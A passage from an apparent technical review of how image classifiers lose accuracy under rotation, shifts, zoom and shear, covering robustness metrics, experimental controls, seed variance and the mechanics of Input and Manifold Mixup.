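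Clean accuracy explained 79% of the variation in characteristic scale. The fitted line was 1.639 − 1.282 × clean accuracy, which predicts a characteristic scale of 0.74 for a classifier with 70% clean accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Kirupakaran then subtracts the predicted scale from the observed one and interprets a positive remainder as extra tolerance. Under the study's own definition, a positive remainder means less tolerance, because a classifier with a larger characteristic scale needs a larger picture. The study therefore presents the transformer Swin-T, which has the largest positive remainder (+0.057), as the most tolerant for its accuracy when it is the least tolerant.

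Retention is also flawed because it favours poor classifiers. The classifier mentioned earlier that answers "dog" to every picture scores 10% on CIFAR-10 before and after any deformation, so its retention is 100%. A good classifier that a deformation reduces to guessing also keeps some retention. With ten classes, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 10% leaves a retention of 11%.

### Effective robustness

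Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes clean accuracy into account without dividing by it. They define effective robustness as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is the accuracy on the changed one, and β gives the acc₂ to expect of an ordinary network with that acc₁.

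*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes how to fit the function β using many ordinary networks. The tester measures both accuracies for each of these networks and converts them with the logit function, ln *x* − ln(1 − *x*), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The tester then fits a straight line to the converted accuracies, uses it to predict the logit of acc₂ for the new network, and converts the prediction back to an accuracy.

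Taori and colleagues pair this measure with relative robustness, which is a network's deformed accuracy with the method minus its deformed accuracy without it. They require a useful method to have both above zero. For example, on a test that compares neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist tiny malicious pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected, but it was much lower to begin with.

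In this invented example, the reference line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale. The odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong answer) on deformed pictures are then a fixed multiple of the odds on clean ones, here 2/9. An ordinary network with 75% accuracy on clean pictures has odds of 3, which fall to 2/3 on deformed pictures, or 40% accuracy.

| Invented figures | Ordinary training | Method A | Method B |
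|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Deformed accuracy | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| Retention | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| Deformed accuracy the line predicts | 40% | 47.1% | 36.4% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | −5.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Relative robustness | – | +2 points | +1 point |

Method A has the highest deformed accuracy but the lowest retention. It is still the best choice of these three networks because it classifies more pictures correctly, deformed or not. Its negative effective robustness matters for understanding why it does better. According to the line, an ordinary network that reached 80% clean accuracy by other means, such as more layers, would score 47% on the deformed pictures and beat A. Method B is less accurate on clean pictures but has changed how the network handles deformation, so it may be worth developing further.

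The weak point of the measure is the line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 ordinary networks and warn that other kinds of change may follow a different trend, which may also depend on the architecture. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found clear linear trends for some artificial corruptions of ImageNet pictures and a wide scatter for others. To use the measure on deformed CIFAR-100 pictures, a tester would have to train ordinary networks of different sizes and check that their results fall near a line. Readers of a published table with only one ordinary network cannot make this check, and can only compare clean accuracy, deformed accuracy and retention.

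Networks trained on different image collections are even harder to compare, because images that resemble one network's training data may not resemble another's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore plots the same shifted accuracy against clean accuracy on each of two collections.

### Controls

A comparison of two training methods should change only the method and keep the architecture, number of passes through the data, learning-rate schedule and augmentation the same. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the training budget and schedule identical when they trained ten architectures with and without an added loss term, which rewarded similar internal representations for a clean object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies. They also trained with the altered copies but without the new term. Most of the gain remained,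 which showed that it came from the copies and not the loss term. The term mainly limited the damage that the copies did to other abilities.

Two further test sets help to find out what a drop in accuracy consists of.

The first has the black border without the shrinking. Stopping the 140% zoom-out before the shrinking leaves a picture about 45 pixels wide with the object at its usual size. Convolutional networks that average over all positions at the end accept this larger input, and any drop in accuracy on it comes from the border. For a network with a fixed input size, the tester can paint a black frame five pixels wide over the picture's edge, but this hides about half of the picture, which exaggerates the effect. The border can matter a good deal. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black filling and tested them with mirrored filling, or the reverse, accuracy fell markedly.

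The second is resampled but not deformed. To match the blur of a 60% zoom-in, the tester can shrink the whole CIFAR picture to 19×19 pixels and enlarge it again, which keeps the normal framing. For rotations, the tester can shift the picture half a pixel horizontally and vertically with bilinear sampling, which makes every output pixel the average of four neighbours.

Networks can detect marks of resampling that people overlook. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) studied models that estimate how far a photograph has been rotated. Two models trained in the usual way gained 23 and 29 points in accuracy when the test photographs contained a rotated pixel grid that revealed the angle. For models trained on pictures without this cue, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points. These models were trained to estimate the angle, which a classifier has no need to do.

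The last control is to tune each regulariser's settings on undeformed pictures held back from training, with the same number of trials for each method. A researcher who picks settings by their score on the deformed test set has indirectly used the "unseen" deformations in training. The random seed, which fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its pictures, counts as a setting too. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds exceeded 95%. When Jordan ranked the runs on one half of the test pictures, the best quarter did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

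### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy on it differs somewhat from the accuracy on all pictures of the same kind. For *n* pictures and an accuracy *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 10,000 pictures at 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about one point either way. At 5% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points.

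Retention is affected by errors in both of the quantities used to calculate it. In the invented example, the ordinary network's retention of 53.3% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap between it and method A (52.5%) is within sampling noise. Method B's lead of 3.6 points is larger than sampling error would explain.

Comparing two methods is more precise when both are scored on the same deformed pictures. Suppose that, of 10,000 pictures, 900 are classified correctly only by the first method and 700 only by the second. The pictures on which the methods agree cancel out, so the difference is 200 pictures, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly √(900 + 700) = 40 pictures, or 0.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.7 points.

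### Differences between training runs

The sampling formula treats each network as fixed, but training again with another seed produces a different network. On clean pictures, the effect on accuracy is small. Jordan's standard deviation between fully trained runs was 0.15 points, nearly all of it because different runs miss different borderline pictures. On new pictures of the same kind, the true accuracies would differ by only about 0.03 points. Less accurate networks can vary more. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 500 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found accuracies of 90.5% and 91.0% equally common.

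Accuracy varies more between training runs on pictures unlike the training set. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 points on the standard test set and between 0.18 and 0.26 points on three sets of unfamiliar pictures, such as sketches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) likewise found that networks differing only in their starting weights varied far more on some corrupted versions of ImageNet than on the standard test set. Faramarzi and colleagues trained with each method five times, and the standard deviation reached 1.0 point on rotated and sheared pictures and 2.7 points on rescaled ones.

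*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports an extreme case. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and measured the share of pictures for which a program could prove that no tiny pixel change would alter the answer. Clean accuracy varied by 0.06 points between seeds, while the proven share varied by up to 28.9 points. They tested only 100 pictures per network, and they tested pixel changes rather than rotations, but the example shows that stable clean accuracy does not guarantee stable robustness. None of the 11 earlier papers they surveyed on this measure gave a confidence interval.

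Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, combine the two sources of error by adding their squares:

SE² = SE²(pictures) + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between runs of the two methods. With the paired standard error of 0.4 points from above and a spread of 1 point for each method, the total is 1.5 points. A lead of 2 points from one run each is then unconvincing. With the average of five runs for each method, the spread terms shrink to a fifth and the total falls to about 0.75 points, so the same lead is fairly solid. More test pictures would not have achieved this. In the simulations of Sanchez and colleagues, which concern medical images, a lead of 1 point remained unreliable at any test-set size when the spread between runs was 1 point.

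Three runs are better than one but still few. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two variants of a system over three seeds and found a mean difference of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. The interval is wide partly because three differences give an uncertain estimate of the spread, so the standard error is multiplied by 4.3, compared with 2.8 for five differences and 2.3 for ten. If the differences had varied just as much over ten seeds, the interval would have extended about 0.2 points either side of the mean.

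Using the same deformed pictures for both training methods helps the comparison, but giving them the same seeds helps little. Jordan changed a single starting weight by 0.1% and kept everything else the same. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing the training method alters far more than one weight, so runs of the two methods that share a seed are hardly more alike than runs that don't.

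An interval that includes zero does not prove that two methods are equal. To test for equality, Chowdhury and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Their two best models both had an accuracy of 82.3% on corrupted objects and passed with a margin of 2 percentage points, although the top-ranked model varied between seeds.

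Comparing two methods on many test sets also produces some differences by chance. If the methods were truly equal on all 17 deformed sets of a recipe like the one described earlier, a test at the 5% level would still give a significant difference on about one of them. A lead at a single zoom setting is therefore weak evidence unless the method also leads at neighbouring settings.

### Checklist for a published table

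- Find the clean accuracy of every method and compute the retention if the table omits it.
- Where ranges are nested, work out the accuracy of the outer bands.
- For worst-case accuracy, look for the size of the grid or the number of random draws.
- Check that all methods share the architecture, training length and augmentation, and that the augmentation leaves out the tested deformations.
- Look for the border fill and the interpolation rule, and for any test that separates their effect from the deformation.
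- Find out which pictures the researchers used to tune each method and to pick the final network.
- Count the training runs. With a single run, treat leads of 1 or 2 points on deformed pictures as undecided.
- Ignore differences at strengths where every method is close to guessing.

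## How much accuracy ordinary training loses

The standard training recipe for image classifiers uses random crops and horizontal flips, according to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), so it leaves out rotations and shears. The accuracy lost on them depends heavily on how the tester chooses the rotation or shear.

### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST (28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits), a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width, or did both, and filled the gaps with black. To find the worst case, they tried all 775 combinations of rotation and shift in their grid.

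| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeformed | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random shift | 98.6% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| Random rotation | 95.7% | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst shift of 25 | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Worst rotation of 31 | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts on all three image sets, and the two together reduce it by more than the sum of their separate losses. On CIFAR-10 the separate losses add up to about 21 points, but the combined loss is 31.7 points.

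The gap between the random and worst-case rows is much larger. Networks misclassify most pictures at only a few points of the grid, but on CIFAR-10 they misclassify nearly every picture at one or more points. A network may also be wrong at one angle and right a few degrees further on, so testing only the largest angle in a range would miss many errors.

Because of this scatter, the usual way of finding a network's weak points fails. For attacks that change pixel values, researchers use the gradient to find the small change that raises the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat. Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to the angle and the two shifts, starting from a random setting and taking 200 steps.

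| Search method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A gradient search of 200 steps found about as many errors as a single random draw. To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for individual pictures. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search stops at the nearest one. The loss also has many peaks under pixel attacks, but they tend to have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search climbs. Grid search avoids the problem and is feasible here because only three numbers vary, whereas a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values.

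A gradient-based search alone would have put the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 63%, but a grid search found it was below 3%. The grid figure is an upper limit, because a finer grid could find more failures but not fewer.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist tiny malicious pixel changes. It scored 58.3% on random combinations of the deformations and 6.0% in the worst case, close to the ordinary network's scores, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower. Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another, which is a reason for caution about regularisers too. The experiments do not cover shear or zoom, and they use a single range for each deformation, so they do not show how accuracy changes as a deformation grows.

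### Changes of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, asked how often a network changes its answer when the picture changes by one pixel. They made the same kind of change to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, rather than searching for a harmful one, and showed the pictures to six pretrained convolutional networks.

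In one version they cut a random square out of the picture, resized it to the network's input size and moved the square by one pixel, which imitates the cropping used in training. In another they shrank the picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels and moved it by one pixel. They repeated this with a border filled in from neighbouring colours, and also tried enlarging the small picture from 100 to 101 pixels without moving it.

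People could not tell apart the two pictures in any of these pairs. The five networks with published figures changed their top answer on 5% to 14% of the cropped pictures and 11% to 29% of the small pictures on black. Part of the spread comes from the software, since one library's ResNet-50 changed its answer on 29% of the small pictures and another library's on 20%.

These percentages measure invariance, not lost accuracy. A network that changes its answer may go from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. If the first two happened equally often, accuracy would stay the same. The experiment does show that individual predictions are fragile, so some answers on a deformed test set are likely to flip for reasons unrelated to the size of the deformation.

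### Accuracy curves from 2026

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at each strength of rotation and scaling, as side experiments in a study of shifts. They took VGG-16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, trained new final layers on 60,000 photographs from 160 classes, and tested it on 10,000 others.

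Accuracy fell linearly as the rotation angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees, and was still above 62% at 20 degrees. Clean accuracy was about 73%, judging by the same study's figures for shifts, so a 20-degree rotation lowered accuracy by roughly ten points, or half a point per degree. The ImageNet result of Engstrom and colleagues fits this rate. Their ResNet-50 lost 8.1 points under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, which average 15 degrees. On CIFAR-10 the loss was over a point per degree.

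For scale, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tried factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and found a bell-shaped curve that peaked at the original size, so both enlarging and shrinking hurt. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact values at the small end, because they avoided black borders by tiling copies of the photograph around it before deforming it. A half-size picture therefore shares the frame with parts of its own copies, which makes this a different test from shrinking a picture onto a black background.

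The accuracy curve has a different shape when training covers part of the rotation range. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a very small network on the MNIST digits 0 to 8, placed over random checkerboards. The training images were upright or rotated by 36 or 72 degrees in either direction.

| Rotation (either direction) | In training? | Accuracy of the plain network |
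|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | 77% |
| 36° | yes | 78–79% |
| 72° | yes | 74–75% |
| 108° | no | 31–32% |
| 144° | no | 25–26% |
| 180° | no | 26% |

Accuracy was nearly flat inside the trained range but fell by more than 40 points one step outside it. Vertical shifts showed the same pattern. Accuracy was 78% to 83% for the trained shifts of up to 4 pixels, about half at 6 pixels, and 14% at 10 pixels in the worse direction, where guessing among nine classes would give 11%. The network had learned the particular deformations in its training set and little about rotation or shifting in general.

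The plain network was a weak baseline for a method that undoes the deformation inside the network. It has no convolutional layers, so it lacks the built-in tolerance for shifts that most image classifiers have. Its accuracy probably drops more steeply than a larger network's would.

High accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on transformed ones. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on upright MNIST digits and reached 99.35% accuracy. The model scored 55.48% on digits under affine deformations, which include rotation, shear, rescaling and shifts, and 87.95% on digits warped as if photographed at an angle. Because the affine set mixes several deformations, the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

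### Large pretrained models

Many current systems start from a model that a large company trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. The evidence on whether such a collection contains enough tilted and distant objects to make rotation and zoom harmless is patchy, partly because researchers tend to test other things. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six models from two leading families: OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, and Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million pictures without labels. Their nine perturbations include JPEG compression, blur, fog and noise, but no rotation, shear or zoom.

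In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that a version of CLIP adapted to pictures without backgrounds named computer-drawn objects correctly only 12% of the time from the hardest viewpoints. This is close to a worst-case figure, because they ranked each object's viewpoints by how much probability the classifier gave to the correct name. The viewpoints also come from moving a camera around the object, which reveals and hides parts of it and is harder for the classifier than turning a flat picture.

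*What DINO saw* (2026) provides a cleaner test of rotation, although its task is segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to each part of a picture. The experimenters kept DINOv2 fixed and trained a linear layer on its features. They then rotated the test pictures by 90 degrees, rotated the resulting features back, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotation lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456, and flipping the pictures upside down lowered it to 0.476. Shifting the pictures, with the part that left one side re-entering at the other, barely changed the score, which was 0.760.

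Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, seem to do better at naming rotated objects. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and four open Qwen models, all from 2025. Each model saw a pair of pictures of an object, one of them turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and chose the object's name from seven options, such as dog, guitar and house. All six scored 100% on photographs and at least 94.5% on sketches.

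This is weaker evidence about rotation than it seems, because the other picture in the pair was upright, and a model that ignored the rotated copy would have scored the same. Seven very different classes are also easier to tell apart than ImageNet's thousand.

The same models had more trouble when the question was about the rotation itself. Qiu and colleagues showed them two letters and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. For printed English letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the genuine matches and Gemini-2.5-Pro 79%. The smaller Qwen models nearly always answered no. When printed letters were instead shrunk to as little as a tenth of their size, every model was right at least 98% of the time. This comparison slightly favours shrinking, because the researchers told the models to ignore differences in size in that test.

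*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested models on pictures and text turned by 180 degrees. Many could read both the upright and the turned version but could not predict from the upright version what the turned one would show. So a poor score on a rotation puzzle, such as matching two letters, is weak evidence that a model will misname turned objects, and naming them correctly is weak evidence that it understands rotation.

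### Where the loss comes from

The results of Alabau-Bosque and colleagues are consistent with the idea that rotation lowers accuracy by weakening the responses of filters tuned to one orientation. They replaced the final layers of VGG-16, which depend on where a feature appears, with an average over all positions. This reduced the average accuracy loss under shifts from 9 points to 6, but the altered network did no better than the original under rotation. The loss under rotation must therefore have a cause other than the change in features' positions, and they point to the filters.

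The DINOv2 result supports the same conclusion for transformers. The test used quarter turns, so neither blur nor black corners can explain the fall. The model's position encoding can't explain much of it either, since a version of DINOv2 with an encoding that reduces its bias towards particular places in the picture scored 0.445 after the turn.

According to Azulay and Weiss, downsampling between layers causes much of the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. Suppose a filter detects a feature at one position, so that a row of its output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh values, it loses the feature. If the picture moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the network keeps the feature.

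The standard fix is to blur before skipping. With blurring weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the kept values are 0, 4, 4, 0 in the first case and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the second. Both add up to 8, so an average over positions no longer depends on the shift. But networks also apply non-linear rules. A rule that sets every value up to 5 to zero leaves only zeros in the first case and a 6 in the second, so the average depends on the shift again. This may be why networks built with such blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time when the picture was much smaller than usual.

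Two further experiments support the explanation. Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR-10 network that skips no positions. Its answers did not change under shifts, and its accuracy was about the same, at 80%. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted MNIST digits pixel by pixel, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the network's skipping distance.

Skipping also matters for rotation and zoom, because a slight turn or enlargement gives each small part of the picture a different small shift. But it cannot be the main cause of the loss at large angles, because even the network that skips nothing is invariant only to shifts.

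Random cropping should in principle teach a network to ignore a one-pixel shift, since the original and shifted pictures are equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that the network learns this only for pictures that resemble its training set, and that ImageNet is very uniform because of how people take photographs. For example, nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face.

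One experiment compared each test picture with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, as measured by a network's own features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for pictures with close neighbours, but did so nearly 30% of the time for pictures without them, even though all the pictures had the same kind of cropping as in training. Object size had a similar effect. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers when the picture nearly filled the frame and about 30% when it was 100 pixels wide.

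Singhal and colleagues also attribute CLIP's failures to internet photographs being mostly upright and well lit. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it by changing the mix of orientations in a large training set.

**Borders and lost content.** Part of the loss could come from the corners that a rotation cuts off. Engstrom and colleagues padded every picture with black so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. Random rotations and shifts then lowered accuracy by 21.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.7 without padding, and by 27.0 points on ImageNet, compared with 12.6. Lost content may explain some of the damage on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain the damage on ImageNet. Padding also changes the framing, so the padded and unpadded figures are hard to compare exactly.

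Black borders do not seem to be the main cause of the accuracy loss elsewhere either. Tiling left no black borders in the VGG-16 tests, and accuracy still fell steadily as the rotation angle increased.

### Which deformations cost most

Any ranking depends on the strengths that the testers chose, but retention at least puts the results on one scale.

| Deformation | Model and data | Undeformed | Deformed | Retention |
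|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shift, up to 3 pixels | CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues | 92.6% | 88.5% | 96% |
| Random rotation, up to 30° | the same network | 92.6% | 75.4% | 81% |
| Random rotation, up to 30° | their ImageNet ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 67.9% | 89% |
| Perspective warp | MNIST ResNet-18 of Kim and colleagues | 99.4% | 88.0% | 89% |
| Affine mixture | the same network | 99.4% | 55.5% | 56% |
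| Quarter turn | DINOv2 segmentation in *What DINO saw* | 0.762 | 0.456 | 60% |
| Shrinking to 0.6 times the size | plain network in the S2P-Net experiments | 99.8% | 20.8% | 21% |

Small shifts reduce accuracy only slightly on average. Rotations of up to 30 degrees remove between a tenth and a fifth of the accuracy on photographs, and large rotations remove far more. Shrinking can do the most damage, but the figure in the last row comes from a network trained on objects of only one size. Training on ImageNet with random crops includes many sizes, so those networks should lose less accuracy.

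Accuracy also seems to fall more on small images. Besides the CIFAR-10 result, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network of Verma and colleagues scored only 53.0% on rotations of up to 20 degrees. Shear is the least studied of the three transformations. These experiments include it only in the affine mixture, so its separate effect on accuracy has to come from tests like those of Verma and colleagues.

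### Whether larger models or more data help

Kirupakaran compared 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, with between 3.5 and 88.6 million parameters. Larger models tolerated shrinking better, and parameter count alone explained 37% of the variation in the smallest scale at which a classifier keeps a set share of its accuracy. But larger models are usually also more accurate on clean images. Clean accuracy alone explained 79% of the variation, and adding parameter count raised that by about 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that a larger model would tolerate shrinking no better than an equally accurate smaller one.

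The correlation with clean accuracy stayed between −0.86 and −0.91 whichever model Kirupakaran left out. The model's family made no significant difference, but with only 20 models across seven families, the test could easily miss a real one.

The study has two larger gaps. Kirupakaran never states what share of accuracy a classifier had to keep, so the needed scales can't be converted into losses in percentage points. The study also doesn't describe how the pictures were shrunk, and putting a small picture on a black frame, as in the zoom-out tests described earlier, is a different test from lowering the resolution and enlarging the picture again. All 20 models were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison can't show the effect of the amount of training data.

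The evidence on model size is thinner and less consistent for rotation. Lindner and colleagues found that ViT-B16 did worse than ResNet-50 on objects at random angles, although it has more than three times as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues found that size helped Qwen2.5 models in the matching task. The model with 32 billion parameters judged 78% of photograph pairs correctly, against 59% for the one with 7 billion, where guessing gives 50%. But a newer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored only 65%, so something besides size must matter.

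Training on more images has not removed the sensitivity to rotation. Qiu and colleagues compared the features that four pretrained image encoders produce for a letter and for its rotated copy. For every encoder, the features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then diverged. DINOv2's features diverged most, despite its 142 million training images. Those of Google's SigLIP and the encoder in one of the Qwen models diverged less.

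A classifier can ignore feature changes that have no bearing on the class, so these curves do not rank models by accuracy. In Kirupakaran's study, how stable a model's features were under shrinking had almost no correlation (−0.003) with how well it kept its accuracy.

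## How hidden-layer interpolation works, and why it might help

Hidden-layer interpolation trains a network on blends of two ordinary examples, so any gain on deformed images must come indirectly, through the blends' effect on the hidden layers.

### Input Mixup

The older and simpler method blends the pictures themselves. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train on averages of two randomly chosen examples, (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′):

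*x̃* = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*x*′,
*ỹ* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*y*′.

Here *y* is the label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, mixing a photograph of a ship with one of a dog gives an image of the ship with a fainter dog on top, labelled 70% ship and 30% dog.

The program draws λ from the distribution Beta(α, α), which is symmetric about one half, and α controls how strong the mixing is. At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most blends look like a single picture. At α = 2, only about 6% of the draws fall in those ranges. As α approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary training.

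Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* that Input Mixup's average loss stays the same if each blend keeps the full label of its first picture and λ is drawn from Beta(α + 1, α). This distribution favours the first picture, giving it two thirds of the weight on average when α = 1. Input Mixup therefore amounts to ordinary training with an unrelated, usually fainter picture overlaid on each labelled one. Both pictures stay upright and keep their normal size.

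Zhang and colleagues wanted the network to behave linearly between training examples because they expected this to reduce erratic predictions on pictures outside the training set. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at points between pairs of training pictures. The network trained with mixing predicted a class that belonged to neither picture less often than the network trained without it, and its output changed less steeply.

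Accuracy on undeformed pictures improved too. The test error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 fell from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network's accuracy rose by 0.2 points after 90 passes through the data and 1.5 points after 200, so the method needs long training. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped on ImageNet, but large values left the network unable to fit its training data. Averaging three or more pictures brought no further gain, and neither did mixing only pictures of the same class.

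### Manifold Mixup in five steps

The average of two photographs is not a photograph of anything. Verma and colleagues argue that averages make more sense deeper in the network, where activations describe the content of the picture at a higher level and a simple linear classifier can often separate the classes. Each training step of Manifold Mixup goes as follows:

1. The program picks a layer *k* at random from a set *S* of eligible layers. The set may include the input, which counts as layer 0.
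2. It runs two batches of labelled pictures through the network as far as layer *k*, which gives the activations *g*ₖ(*x*) and *g*ₖ(*x*′).
3. It draws λ from Beta(α, α) and averages the activations and the labels with that weight.
4. It passes the averaged activations through the remaining layers.
5. It compares the output with the averaged label and uses the gradient to update every layer, including those below layer *k*.

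In practice the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first, and all pictures in a batch share one layer and one λ. Drawing the layer and λ separately for each picture gave the same performance. If *S* contains only the input, the method is Input Mixup.

Written as a formula, training minimises

L(*f*) = E[ ℓ( *f*ₖ(Mix(*g*ₖ(*x*), *g*ₖ(*x*′))), Mix(*y*, *y*′) ) ],

where Mix(*a*, *b*) = λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*, ℓ is the loss for one example, and E is the average over random pairs of examples, random λ and random *k*.

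Take a layer with only three activations. Suppose a ship produces (2, 0, 1), a dog produces (0, 4, 1), and λ is 0.7. The blend is

0.7 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 4, 1) = (1.4, 1.2, 1.0).

With the classes ship, dog and vulture, the blended label is (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the remaining layers turn the blend into the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cross-entropy loss is −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.72. A network that is nearly certain of the ship, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a loss of 1.40. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, reached only when the probabilities match the label exactly. Training on blends therefore discourages confident answers between examples.

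Averaging activations gives a different result from averaging pictures and then computing activations. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the sum is 2 for the ship and −4 for the dog, the activations are 2 and 0, and their blend is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. If the program blends the pictures first, the sum is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2, and the activation is also 0.2. The upper layers therefore receive training examples that Input Mixup would not have produced.

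### Eligible layers, mixing strength and gradients

Verma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with different sets of layers eligible for mixing. The network's layers are grouped into blocks, and "block 1" below means mixing at the output of the first block.

| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| Input only (Input Mixup) | 96.73% | 78.15% |
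| Block 1 only | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| Block 2 only | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 95.32% | 76.46% |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| Input and block 1 | 96.94% | 78.93% |
| Input, blocks 1 and 2 | 97.23% | 79.60% |
| Input, blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.92% | 80.18% |

Mixing only in block 2, or only in blocks 2 and 3, did no better than ordinary training. Every set that helped included the input or block 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that averages become more useful as the layers become more abstract. The results do support combining the input with a few hidden layers, which beat Input Mixup by up to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. In similar runs of the same network, the standard deviation over five repeats was about 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.4 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the smaller differences on CIFAR-100 mean little.

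The best α depends on the dataset, and a value copied from one dataset to another may make the network worse. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Manifold Mixup rose steadily from 96.76% at α = 0.5 to 97.23% at α = 2, while Input Mixup stayed between 96.68% and 96.84%. On Tiny-ImageNet, Manifold Mixup did best at α = 0.2, with 58.7% against 55.5% for ordinary training, but reached only 48.1% at α = 2.

Verma and colleagues tested whether the layers below the mixing point matter by blocking the gradient there, so that each blend updated only the layers above it.

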